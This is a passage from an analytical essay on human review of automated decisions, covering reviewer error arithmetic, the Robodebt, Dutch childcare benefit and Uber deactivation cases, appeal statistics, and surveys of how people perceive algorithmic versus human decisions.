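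The social workers understood that the score summarised the past and left out the present circumstances they were assessing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, even when compared with the better of the two alone. A bail judge and a risk score, by contrast, both forecast the same behaviour, so an override often just replaces one forecast with another. The judges' task was at least as clearly defined as the social workers', which suggests that a clear task doesn't help much unless the reviewer has something of their own to contribute.

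Group discussion may also have helped. The teams had to decide unanimously, so a worker still upset by the previous day's case would have had to persuade several colleagues. Grimon and Mills could not compare teams with individuals. Larger teams using the score produced fairer results on some measures, but there was no clear difference in harm between larger and smaller teams.

Time is harder to assess. About three quarters of the discussions took less than 15 minutes, which is short but still far more than the bank reviewer's four minutes. The trial varied only access to the score, so it cannot show how much each of these conditions contributed.

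### When checking every case adds errors

Some simple arithmetic shows how the same reviewer can improve one system and make another worse. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. Let *h* be the probability that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and *f* the probability that he spoils a right one. The share of wrong decisions after review is then:

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

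The sum is the errors the reviewer misses plus the errors he adds. Suppose he corrects 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly changes 5% of correct ones. These figures are invented, but such a reviewer would seem fairly competent. The table shows the results when he checks 1,000 decisions.

| System's errors | Errors he misses | Errors he adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 57 |
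| 77 | 31 | 46 | 77 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| 300 | 120 | 35 | 155 |

Review reduces errors only if *e* is greater than *f*/(*h* + *f*), which here is about 7.7%. Below that point, review adds errors, because nearly every file is already right and the reviewer has few mistakes to fix.

When developers improve a system, its error rate can fall below the break-even point even if the reviewer remains as good as ever. If the system makes 20 errors per 1,000 outputs, the reviewer is useful only if he spoils fewer than about 1.2% of the correct outputs. He might manage this if he trusts the better system more, but the remaining errors may also be harder to spot, so he may correct fewer of them.

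A reviewer who approves everything corrects none of the 20 errors, but he does less damage than the conscientious reviewer who raises the total to 57. This is a problem for some of the official guidance Green examined, which treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. Such guidance could encourage reviewers to override more outputs without making them any better at choosing which ones.

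The calculation changes if some errors are worse than others. When the software makes 20 errors per 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 12 and adds 49. Checking every case is then worthwhile if the errors he corrects are, on average, more than about four times as serious as those he adds. This could be true in a welfare office where the software's errors leave families homeless and the reviewer's errors let a few people keep a small payment they shouldn't have had. In a bank, the applicant and the lender may disagree about how serious each error is, because a wrong refusal may leave the applicant without a home and a wrong approval costs the bank money.

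Selecting which cases to review also helps. Suppose the software can identify the 100 decisions it is least sure about, and 12 of the 20 errors are among them. The error rate in this group is 12%, well above the break-even rate. The reviewer corrects about seven errors and adds about four, so the total falls from 20 to about 17. He also has ten times as long for each file.

This works only if the software's confidence is low when it is wrong. If it attaches another woman's debt to the applicant's file with high confidence, the applicant may be the only person who can spot the mistake, which is one reason to let people ask for a review themselves.

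*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which twelve people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades and on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were about how the work felt and how to design it, so they do not show which method catches the most errors.

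The formula applies only to questions with a right answer, so it can't help decide whether a loan officer should make an exception for payments the woman missed while she was in hospital.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One of the more promising remedies is to have reviewers make a preliminary judgement before they see the system's output. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with algorithms. A loan officer who has already decided that an applicant looks reliable has a reason to investigate when the score is low. But if he forecasts poorly and clings to his first impression, he will also override more correct scores. He also has to assess every file from scratch, so the bank saves little of his time.

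Another approach is to show people arguments for both possible answers. In the other experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 participants answered difficult questions with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Half first read arguments the model had written for each of the two answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. The gain may have been too small to detect across all the questions, or the extra doubt may have led them to miss some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

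The evidence on explanations seems contradictory. Green cites studies in which explanations did not help people use predictions well and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. Showing people more of how a model worked even reduced their ability to detect its errors. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved human performance more in experiments where it provided explanations.

Both could be true, because an explanation that persuades people to defer to a good system will improve their average performance while making them less likely to notice its occasional mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that their comparison is exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without them. An explanation that points to something the reviewer can check, such as a particular debt, is probably more useful for catching errors than one that only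 makes the score sound reasonable.

According to Green, training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it, even when people have explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

European regulators have suggested planting errors, which is easier to justify as a way to measure reviewers than as a way to improve them. If a bank planted 50 wrong refusals and its reviewer corrected 30, it could estimate *h* at 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The bank would also have to include clearly correct refusals and count how many the reviewer overturned, because a reviewer who approved every loan would correct all the planted errors. None of the experiments described here tested whether planted errors keep reviewers alert. They might, since a reviewer who sees only one real error in 50 files can easily stop looking. But a reviewer who suspects that any file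 could contain a planted error may start overturning correct refusals.

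## Case reports and appeal records

Experiments measure how well reviewers catch errors in files they are given. In practice, institutions sometimes have nobody review the file, or carry on as before after a reviewer has found an error. Public inquiries and regulators have documented several such cases in detail. These cases cannot be used to estimate how often oversight fails, because governments rarely hold inquiries into systems that work, but they show how a bad system can survive after many people have noticed its faults.

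### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used automated income calculations to demand money back from people who had received welfare benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that the calculation method was inaccurate and did not comply with social security law.

A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office only had totals that employers reported for longer periods, often a whole year. The software divided each total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits in the other half, when she earned nothing. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year, so the software would treat her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight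 for which she had truthfully declared nothing, and could bill her for the benefits she received.

The government compared tax and welfare records before Robodebt. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), officers picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, read each one, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for exact payments. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments, and the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Its designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

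Recipients now had to prove that they did not owe the money. Some needed payslips that were five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Other people had moved and never got the letter. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. If someone didn't reply, the software averaged their income. It could also average the income of someone who logged on and confirmed that the total was correct, and nothing on the screen warned them. By late January 2017, the government had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system.

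*The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in how this online system calculated debts and notified people of them. But people did oversee the scheme as a whole, and several had the chance to stop it. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later didn't mention averaging and wrongly stated that how officials assessed income would not change.

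The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme in 2017. He reported technical problems but was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the available information, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared four other people. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because there was not enough admissible evidence.

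### Tribunal rulings that changed one debt at a time

People who received a Robodebt bill could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The Australian judge Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal questioned the legal basis for income averaging, and about 114 in which it accepted averaging in the circumstances. All 431 were first-level decisions, which the tribunal did not publish. The government generally followed the tribunal's order in each case but continued to average other people's income.

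In March 2017, for example, a tribunal member, Professor Carney, ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions ignored two of the questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful. The department concluded that it had no grounds to appeal, but did not mention his ruling to the tribunal in later cases. When another ruling went against the scheme in 2018, someone recommended not challenging it, because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

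Carney had the authority, competence and independence that European regulators want in a reviewer, and he got the answer right. But his authority covered only the debt under review. According to a Federal Court judgment quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the government could have avoided much of the hardship if it had either heeded the tribunal's decisions or appealed them to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone.

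### The court cases that ended averaging

Two people took the government to the Federal Court in 2019, in the cases known as *Masterton* and *Amato*. Review worked in these cases, although it came late.

In *Masterton*, government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove the debt, because the applicant's income had not been steady. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping this would end the case, instead of defending its method in court. Its lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. In September he advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned the same amount each fortnight.

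The government then settled *Amato* and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. In November 2019 it announced it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. Compensation followed in 2022, when members of a class action received about A$112 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026.

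The court cases succeeded where hundreds of tribunal decisions had failed, mainly because the government could not treat a public court ruling as a problem with one person's file. Reforms to the tribunal system are meant to give ordinary appeals some of the same force. The law that created a new tribunal requires it to publish decisions that its president considers legally significant, and requires the president to tell ministers about systemic problems. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing, and a senior panel can issue guidance that most other members must take into account in similar cases.

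Kyrou is confident that these measures would together prevent another Robodebt. That may be optimistic, because an agency that fears a ruling can still try to end the case by giving the person what she asked for, as the department tried to do in *Masterton*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

People were involved at every stage of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, yet parents were hardly better protected than those affected by Robodebt, whose designers had taken people out of the process.

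The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, used software to help pick out claims for officials to check, and it treated dual nationality as a risk factor. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to pay back thousands of euros, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes how the tax office decided that one mother, Gerda, had committed fraud, stopped all her benefits and demanded €1,500 a month, more than she earned. When she and her husband fell behind, their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two young daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though some of those children might have been removed anyway. By early 2024, 23 of the 722 families who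 had asked for help had their children back.

DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that a first parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part in the treatment of these parents. A second inquiry examined how this could have happened and reported in February 2024. One of its main conclusions, in the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht*, is that the state treated people who had made a small mistake as fraudsters.

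The second inquiry found that Dutch welfare agencies had shifted their attention from helping people to preventing fraud. Stricter laws led them to punish mistakes that were often innocent. Digitisation and budget cuts left people with less help filling in forms, which presumably led to more mistakes. The courts did not protect parents, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

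Another reviewer would probably not have helped many of these parents. If the rules treat a missing signature as a reason to reclaim a year's benefit, a careful reviewer will confirm that the signature is missing. To help the parent, he would need the power to say that the penalty is disproportionate and the willingness to use it. An official reviewing a single file also could not easily see that the authority was choosing files partly by nationality.

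### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software cut off drivers' access to work. The fine is a rare large penalty under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

Uber's systems tracked drivers' behaviour and passenger ratings. The company suspended some drivers whom its systems flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also suspended drivers with low ratings and, according to the AP, permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The French data protection authority, CNIL, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Drivers earned nothing from Uber while they were locked out. The AP also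 found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made the decisions.

The AP acted on complaints from 171 drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, collected and took to the French authority in 2020. The case passed to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It covers incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has since stopped the violations but has appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision.

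Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them, and that it never automated permanent deactivation, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. However, The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber told DutchNews it *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that it never did. The figure of 126 excludes temporary suspensions, and the AP has not published how many drivers those affected.

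Uber's fine may be reduced or overturned. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites an analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR. Even if the fine stands, it does not compensate the drivers. A Swiss group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation for them.

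A human review that evening would have helped a driver locked out on a Friday night more than a fine six years after the first complaint. But a successful review would have restored one account and left the software running, just as the tribunal's rulings left Robodebt running. The collective complaint let a regulator examine the whole practice.

### How many people appealed

Individual appeals leave records, which might show whether a system works. The table compares appeals against debts in general at Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, with appeals against Robodebts. The first row comes from The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) and the second from YourLifeChoices, an Australian website.

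| Appeals to the tribunal | Lodged | Debts set aside | Debts varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrelink debts, March 2016 to March 2017 (mostly before Robodebt) | 2,699 | 960 (36% of appeals lodged) | 132 (5%) |
| Robodebts, July 2016 to March 2018 | 450, of which 416 decided | 141 (34% of appeals decided) | 10 (2%) |

Australian senator Rachel Siewert argued that if the tribunal had set aside a third of the debts that people had the courage to appeal, the debts they had not appealed were worrying too. SBS News' *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal* reports the department's reply that the cases set aside were less than 0.1% of all reviews that had ended in a debt. The department added that people could give the tribunal fresh evidence, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the original decision had been unreasonable.

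Neither figure measures how many debts were wrong. People who appeal may have better cases than people who don't, so Siewert could not assume that a third of all the debts were wrong. The department's percentage is an error rate only if every unappealed debt was correct. It does show that appeals were rare. If 141 cases were less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 141,000 debts, and fewer than one in 300 had led to an appeal.

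The government later gave up the debts based on averaging, which suggests that Siewert was right to worry. Some people who got refunds may still have owed money. The commission accepted that some people had been overpaid, but the government had not proved how much they owed.

The tribunal set aside about the same share of Robodebts as of earlier Centrelink debts, even though the government had replaced officers who checked files with a method that could not prove a debt. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since one is based on appeals lodged and the other on appeals decided, but anyone relying on the reversal rate for a warning would have seen nothing unusual.

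### What appeals do to the number of errors

The results of appeals depend heavily on who appeals. In an invented example, a welfare office refuses 10,000 claims, 800 of them wrongly, and 500 people appeal. The reviewer reverses 70% of the wrong refusals that reach him and 10% of the correct ones.

If 30% of the appeals are justified, he sees 150 wrong refusals and 350 right ones. He corrects 105 of the wrong refusals and mistakenly reverses 35 of the right ones:

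800 − 105 + 35 = 730 wrong outcomes

If only 10% are justified, he corrects 35 errors and adds 45, so the total rises:

800 − 35 + 45 = 810 wrong outcomes

| Share of appeals that are justified | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong outcomes after appeals | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 105 | 35 | 730 | 28% |
| 10% | 35 | 45 | 810 | 16% |
| 8% | 28 | 46 | 818 | about 15% |

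The last row assumes that wrongly and rightly refused people are equally likely to appeal. Since 8% of all refusals are wrong, 8% of the appeals would then be justified, and hearing them would add errors. By the same arithmetic as for reviewers who check every file, appeals reduce errors only if more than 12.5% of them are justified. That requires wrongly refused people to be about 1.6 times as likely to appeal as rightly refused people.

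These totals weight all errors equally. If 10% of appeals are justified, hearing them is still worthwhile as long as a wrong refusal is, on average, more than about 1.3 times as serious as a wrong payment.

Even in the best case, appeals leave most of the wrong refusals in place. When 30% of appeals are justified, 150 of the 800 wrongly refused people appeal. A reviewer who corrected all 150 of those errors and upheld every correct refusal would still leave 650 errors, because the other 650 people never appeal.

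### Whether the right people appeal

Huq claims that wealth and education are better predictors than merit of who appeals. The example separates two worries this raises. If merit hardly affects who appeals, appeals may make decisions less accurate overall. Appeals could also reduce errors but mostly help better-off people, if merit matters somewhat but wealth matters more. In the 30% case, about 19% of wrongly refused people appeal, compared with 4% of rightly refused people, but the wrongly refused people who appeal could still be mostly the better-off ones, and the 650 who don't could be mostly poor.

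Robodebt gives some support to the worry about unequal access. The commission said that people needed confidence and capacity to seek a review. They also had to understand what had happened to them, which was almost impossible to work out from the department's documents. AP research cited by PPC Land found that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions about them. But none of these figures gives the income or education of those who appealed, so they cannot confirm Huq's prediction.

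The idea that appeals mostly bring in false stories has less support. If the Australian tribunal had been as accurate as the reviewer in the example, a 34% success rate would mean that 40% of the appeals were justified, far above the break-even point. The tribunal's real accuracy is unknown, but many people who appealed had good grounds to object to how the government had calculated their debts.

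Robodebt needed a correction for everyone, which fits Huq's preference for audits. However, the Ombudsman's investigation, the closest thing to an independent audit while the scheme was running, helped ministers defend the scheme. It failed partly because an official misled the Ombudsman. Tribunal members who heard one person at a time repeatedly found the underlying fault, but their hearings didn't correct it because the government could ignore their reasoning in the next case. The audits Huq prefers would have been much better informed if someone had collected and published the tribunal's decisions.

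### What a high reversal rate means

It is tempting to read a high reversal rate as proof of a bad system, or a low one as proof of a good system. With the same reviewer and 500 appeals, three very different welfare offices would all see 28% of appeals succeed:

- The first makes 150 wrong refusals in 10,000, and everyone it wrongly refuses appeals.
- The second makes 800 wrong refusals, and 150 of those people appeal.
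- The third makes 3,000 wrong refusals, and people appeal regardless of whether they have a good case.

After the appeals, the first office still has 80 wrong outcomes, the second 730 and the third 2,930. The first office's system makes few errors and its appeals are well chosen, while the third's makes many and its appeals find errors no better than a random sample would. A reversal rate can also rise because applicants bring new evidence, as the Australian department pointed out, or fall because reviewers defer to the software.

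An office could find out which of these it resembles by reopening a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. With a sample of 500 and a reliable way of checking each file, the first office would find no wrong refusals, the second about 34 and the third about 150. If the office also recorded the income and education of the people in the sample and of those who appealed, it could test Huq's prediction.

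## Surveys of how people experience machine decisions

Appeal records show whether a reviewer reversed a refusal, but not how the refused person felt. Researchers who study people's reactions mostly use vignettes, short invented cases that differ only in the decision-maker, the procedure or the outcome.

The woman whose bank refused her a loan might prefer a loan officer to software, feel that the software treated her without respect, or think the procedure unfair. These reactions are easy to confuse but distinct. She could prefer an officer only because she is good at persuading people, or find the software cold but fair. Experiments that measure these reactions separately get different results.

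### Reduced to a percentage

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) interviewed 19 people in a British city for an early study, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. They asked about invented cases involving loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, in which software always decided against the person concerned. One participant objected to "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Others disliked having no chance to negotiate. Some accepted a refusal if the person could have acted differently, and one doubted that anyone could judge a computer that only does what it is told.

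Binns and colleagues then tested four kinds of explanation online, with groups of 325 and 65 people. The kind of explanation mattered mainly when participants could compare several for the same case, which bank customers can rarely do.

Later researchers often quote the remark about percentages, but the study can't show that people mind decisions made by machines more than those made by humans, because it included no human decisions.

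### Feeling like an object

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, compared responses to medical decisions made by a health professional with responses to those made by an AI app. They gave 478 North Americans two or three vignettes each. Some decisions were diagnoses, and others were about who would get a scarce kidney or ventilator. Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how respectfully the decision-maker had treated them and how much they felt treated as an object.

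| Decision | Respect: human | Respect: AI | Treated as an object: human | Treated as an object: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis made | 3.69 | 3.39 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| No diagnosis | 3.55 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Kidney or ventilator given | 3.55 | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| Kidney or ventilator refused | 3.06 | 2.80 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

Ratings of respect depended more on who decided than on the outcome for diagnoses, but more on the outcome for kidneys and ventilators, where the difference between human and AI was not statistically significant. In every case, though, people felt more like objects when the AI decided. Even people who got the kidney or ventilator from an AI felt more like objects than people whom a human refused. But the feeling was mild, with the highest average only about half a point above the middle of the scale.

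Some of the same researchers had earlier run a similar experiment on decisions about staff, such as who gets a place on a training course. The 446 participants rated a manager as more respectful than an AI when the answer was yes (3.88 against 3.29), but there was no significant difference when the answer was no (3.06 against 2.92). People seem to have appreciated a manager's approval more than they resented a machine's refusal. But the AI made them feel more like objects than the manager did, whatever the answer.

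A low score for respect may not mean that someone felt insulted. Some participants in the staff experiment wrote that an algorithm cannot be respectful or disrespectful. Binns and colleagues dropped their questions about respectful treatment partly because the questions made little sense for a computer.

### Fairness in a robot court

In September 2020, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia surveyed 1,710 Americans about fairness for *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). Participants read about John Smith, who was either denied a refund for a camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decider reached the result. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

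On a seven-point scale, participants rated the algorithm's procedure an average of 0.47 points less fair than the human's. A hearing and an understandable decision each raised ratings by about 0.3 points. The gap between human and algorithm was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. The differences between these cases could easily be due to chance, though their order fits the idea that having a human decide matters more when the decision passes judgement on somebody.

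The average ratings below, calculated from the researchers' regression results, show what each improvement did to the gap.

| Procedure | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.21 | 3.91 | 0.30 |
| Hearing | 4.68 | 4.04 | 0.64 |
| Hard to follow | 4.35 | 3.76 | 0.59 |
| Easy to follow | 4.54 | 4.19 | 0.35 |

The hearing helped the human judge more than the algorithm, which widened the gap, while making the decision easier to follow narrowed it. Neither change was statistically significant. If the hearing did widen the gap, one possible reason is that John's hearing before the algorithm meant talking to a computer that transcribed his words, which may not feel much like being heard.

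If a court improves its human and machine procedures equally, people may still prefer the human one. But in practice, the choice may be between a busy judge who decides from written documents alone and a machine procedure that gives everyone a hearing and shows how the decision was reached. From this experiment and a second one, Chen and colleagues conclude that people sometimes see a robot court as at least as fair as a human one.

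### What job seekers would choose

In a larger experiment, reported in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) measured how much people would give up to have a human decide. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two hiring systems. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and the researchers varied its other features independently of its error rate.

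| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides, with AI advising or screening | 27.2 |
| A human reconsiders rejections | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 |
| Somebody independent checks it for bias | 6.8 |

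Applicants valued having a human decide about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. They valued the right to contest a decision and the right to opt out roughly half as much each. Both rights mattered more to them than an audit, although Huq would rather spend money on audits.

Wang and colleagues also tested why applicants value an appeal. If appeals reversed half of the wrongful rejections of qualified applicants, they would help 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at a 10% error rate and 15 in every 100 at 30%. Applicants who cared only about correcting mistakes should therefore value an appeal much more in the less accurate system. But applicants valued it about equally in both, and the results make a difference of more than three percentage points unlikely.

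This fits the view that a hearing matters partly because it respects the person. But applicants may also have doubted that an appeal would work in a company whose system made so many mistakes, or they may not have done the calculation. The choices were hypothetical, and an appeal in the experiment took no time or effort.

What the human does also seems to matter. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier experiment on lending found that adding a human supervisor did not make the procedure seem fairer. They suggest that their own result differed partly because the human in their study made the decision. In another study they cite, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. A quick reply to her complaint may therefore comfort the woman at the bank more than knowing that an employee oversees the software.

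Medical studies have found similar results. *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, a 2025 experiment, found that people trusted a physician's diagnosis more than an AI's, and that involving a human alongside the AI made no difference. In the public discussions described in *Community perspectives on health AI* (2026), participants were happy for AI to offer a second opinion but wanted providers and patients to make the final decision.

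### When people favour the machine

The preference for human decision-makers is weaker where people expect them to show favouritism. In Rolison, Gooding and colleagues' *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (2024), people credited human staff with agency and emotion but thought computer programs were better able to decide without bias or error. In the survey *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, 69% of respondents found AI at least slightly acceptable for this task, and 82% thought it likely to be less biased than humans.

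Experience of discrimination may also affect how people see machine decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes a 2024 American study in which people were generally averse to AI judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more than the majority did. Moritz and Wehner (2026), in *Justice Evaluations of Algorithmic Management*, found that people associate discrimination by algorithms with biased data and opacity, and discrimination by humans with favouritism. They conclude that people's earlier experiences shape how just a system seems to them. For example, someone whom loan officers have repeatedly treated with suspicion has a sensible reason to try having software assess their application.

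### Why people distrust algorithms

Researchers call the preference for humans "algorithm aversion", usually when the algorithm performs better. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that some also use the term when nobody knows which performs better, or even when humans do. In those cases the preference may be no mistake at all. Sunstein and Gaffe emphasise five causes:

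- People want to keep control.
- They have a moral or emotional reaction against judgement by an algorithm.
- They believe that human experts know things the algorithm does not.
- They do not understand why algorithms perform well.
- They forgive a human's errors more readily than an algorithm's.

The experiments support some of these explanations better than others. Ignorance is unlikely to be the whole reason, since Chen and colleagues told participants that the algorithm was very accurate and still found a gap, though some participants may not have believed them. Job seekers valued a human decider at about 29 percentage points when error rates were 10% and 20%, and at 24 points when the rate was 30%. That value should have risen with the error rate if people forgave humans more readily. But the job seekers only read about the error rates, and people may react differently when they watch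 a machine make a mistake.

The evidence that people want control is better. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the allowed adjustments were too small to improve accuracy much.

People are sometimes right to believe that humans know more, as in the case of the woman's hospital stay. Telling her the software's average accuracy would not answer her complaint.

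### Whether familiarity changes the answers

Coglianese expects that people may eventually demand machine decisions, and Shany suspects that the sense of insult is transitional. If they are right, people who know AI better might already mind its decisions less, but there is little sign of this so far. Wang and colleagues found only limited evidence that job seekers' preference for a human varied with their experience of AI evaluation. In the four-country experiment by Carroll and colleagues, neither people's attitudes to AI nor how well they said they understood it significantly affected which ethical principles they valued.

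Neither study followed people over time, so they cannot show how growing familiarity with AI changes a person's views. The robot court experiment took place before chatbots became common, and job seekers still strongly preferred a human in 2026, but the two studies used different questions, so their results cannot establish a trend.

Participants in the study by Carroll and colleagues did not rank dignity highly. With solidarity, the least popular principle, as the baseline, dignity counted for about a third as much as privacy and less than half as much as fairness. No country differed significantly from the overall result on dignity. The largest group, 47% of participants, cared about little except that somebody took responsibility for the system.

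Participants always chose between two AI systems, so these results provide little evidence about how people view human deciders. Someone who wants a loan officer to decide may see no point in an AI system, even if its designers describe it as dignified.

### What a felt insult can prove

Whether an act is insulting depends partly on how people understand it. A bank might mean no contempt by an automated refusal, but if it knows that many customers feel treated as objects, it needs a good reason to carry on. People's understanding matters most for the philosophical argument from contempt, which depends on what automation communicates. The medical and staff experiments give that argument some support, because people felt more like objects even when the AI gave them what they wanted, so disappointment cannot explain the feeling.

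Feelings are much weaker evidence of whether a procedure is fair, because people can resent a fair refusal. In the staff experiment, the manager and the AI used the same data whatever the outcome. Participants who got good news often praised the decision as data-driven, while those who got bad news more often said the data were wrong or incomplete.

People can also put up with treatment they think is wrong. In Wang and colleagues' study, 7.8% of job seekers doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that use it, perhaps because they needed a job. Others may not feel insulted because they have come to expect contempt from officials. Chatbot users gave high ratings to conversations that seemed to have misled them. The German court's objection to cataloguing a whole person would still apply even if people stopped minding that a bank scored their private messages.

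People's attitudes are more useful for choosing what form a right to a human decision should take. People disagree about whether they trust a human or a machine to decide, and some have good reasons to avoid a human. This favours letting people opt out of machine decisions over banning such decisions.
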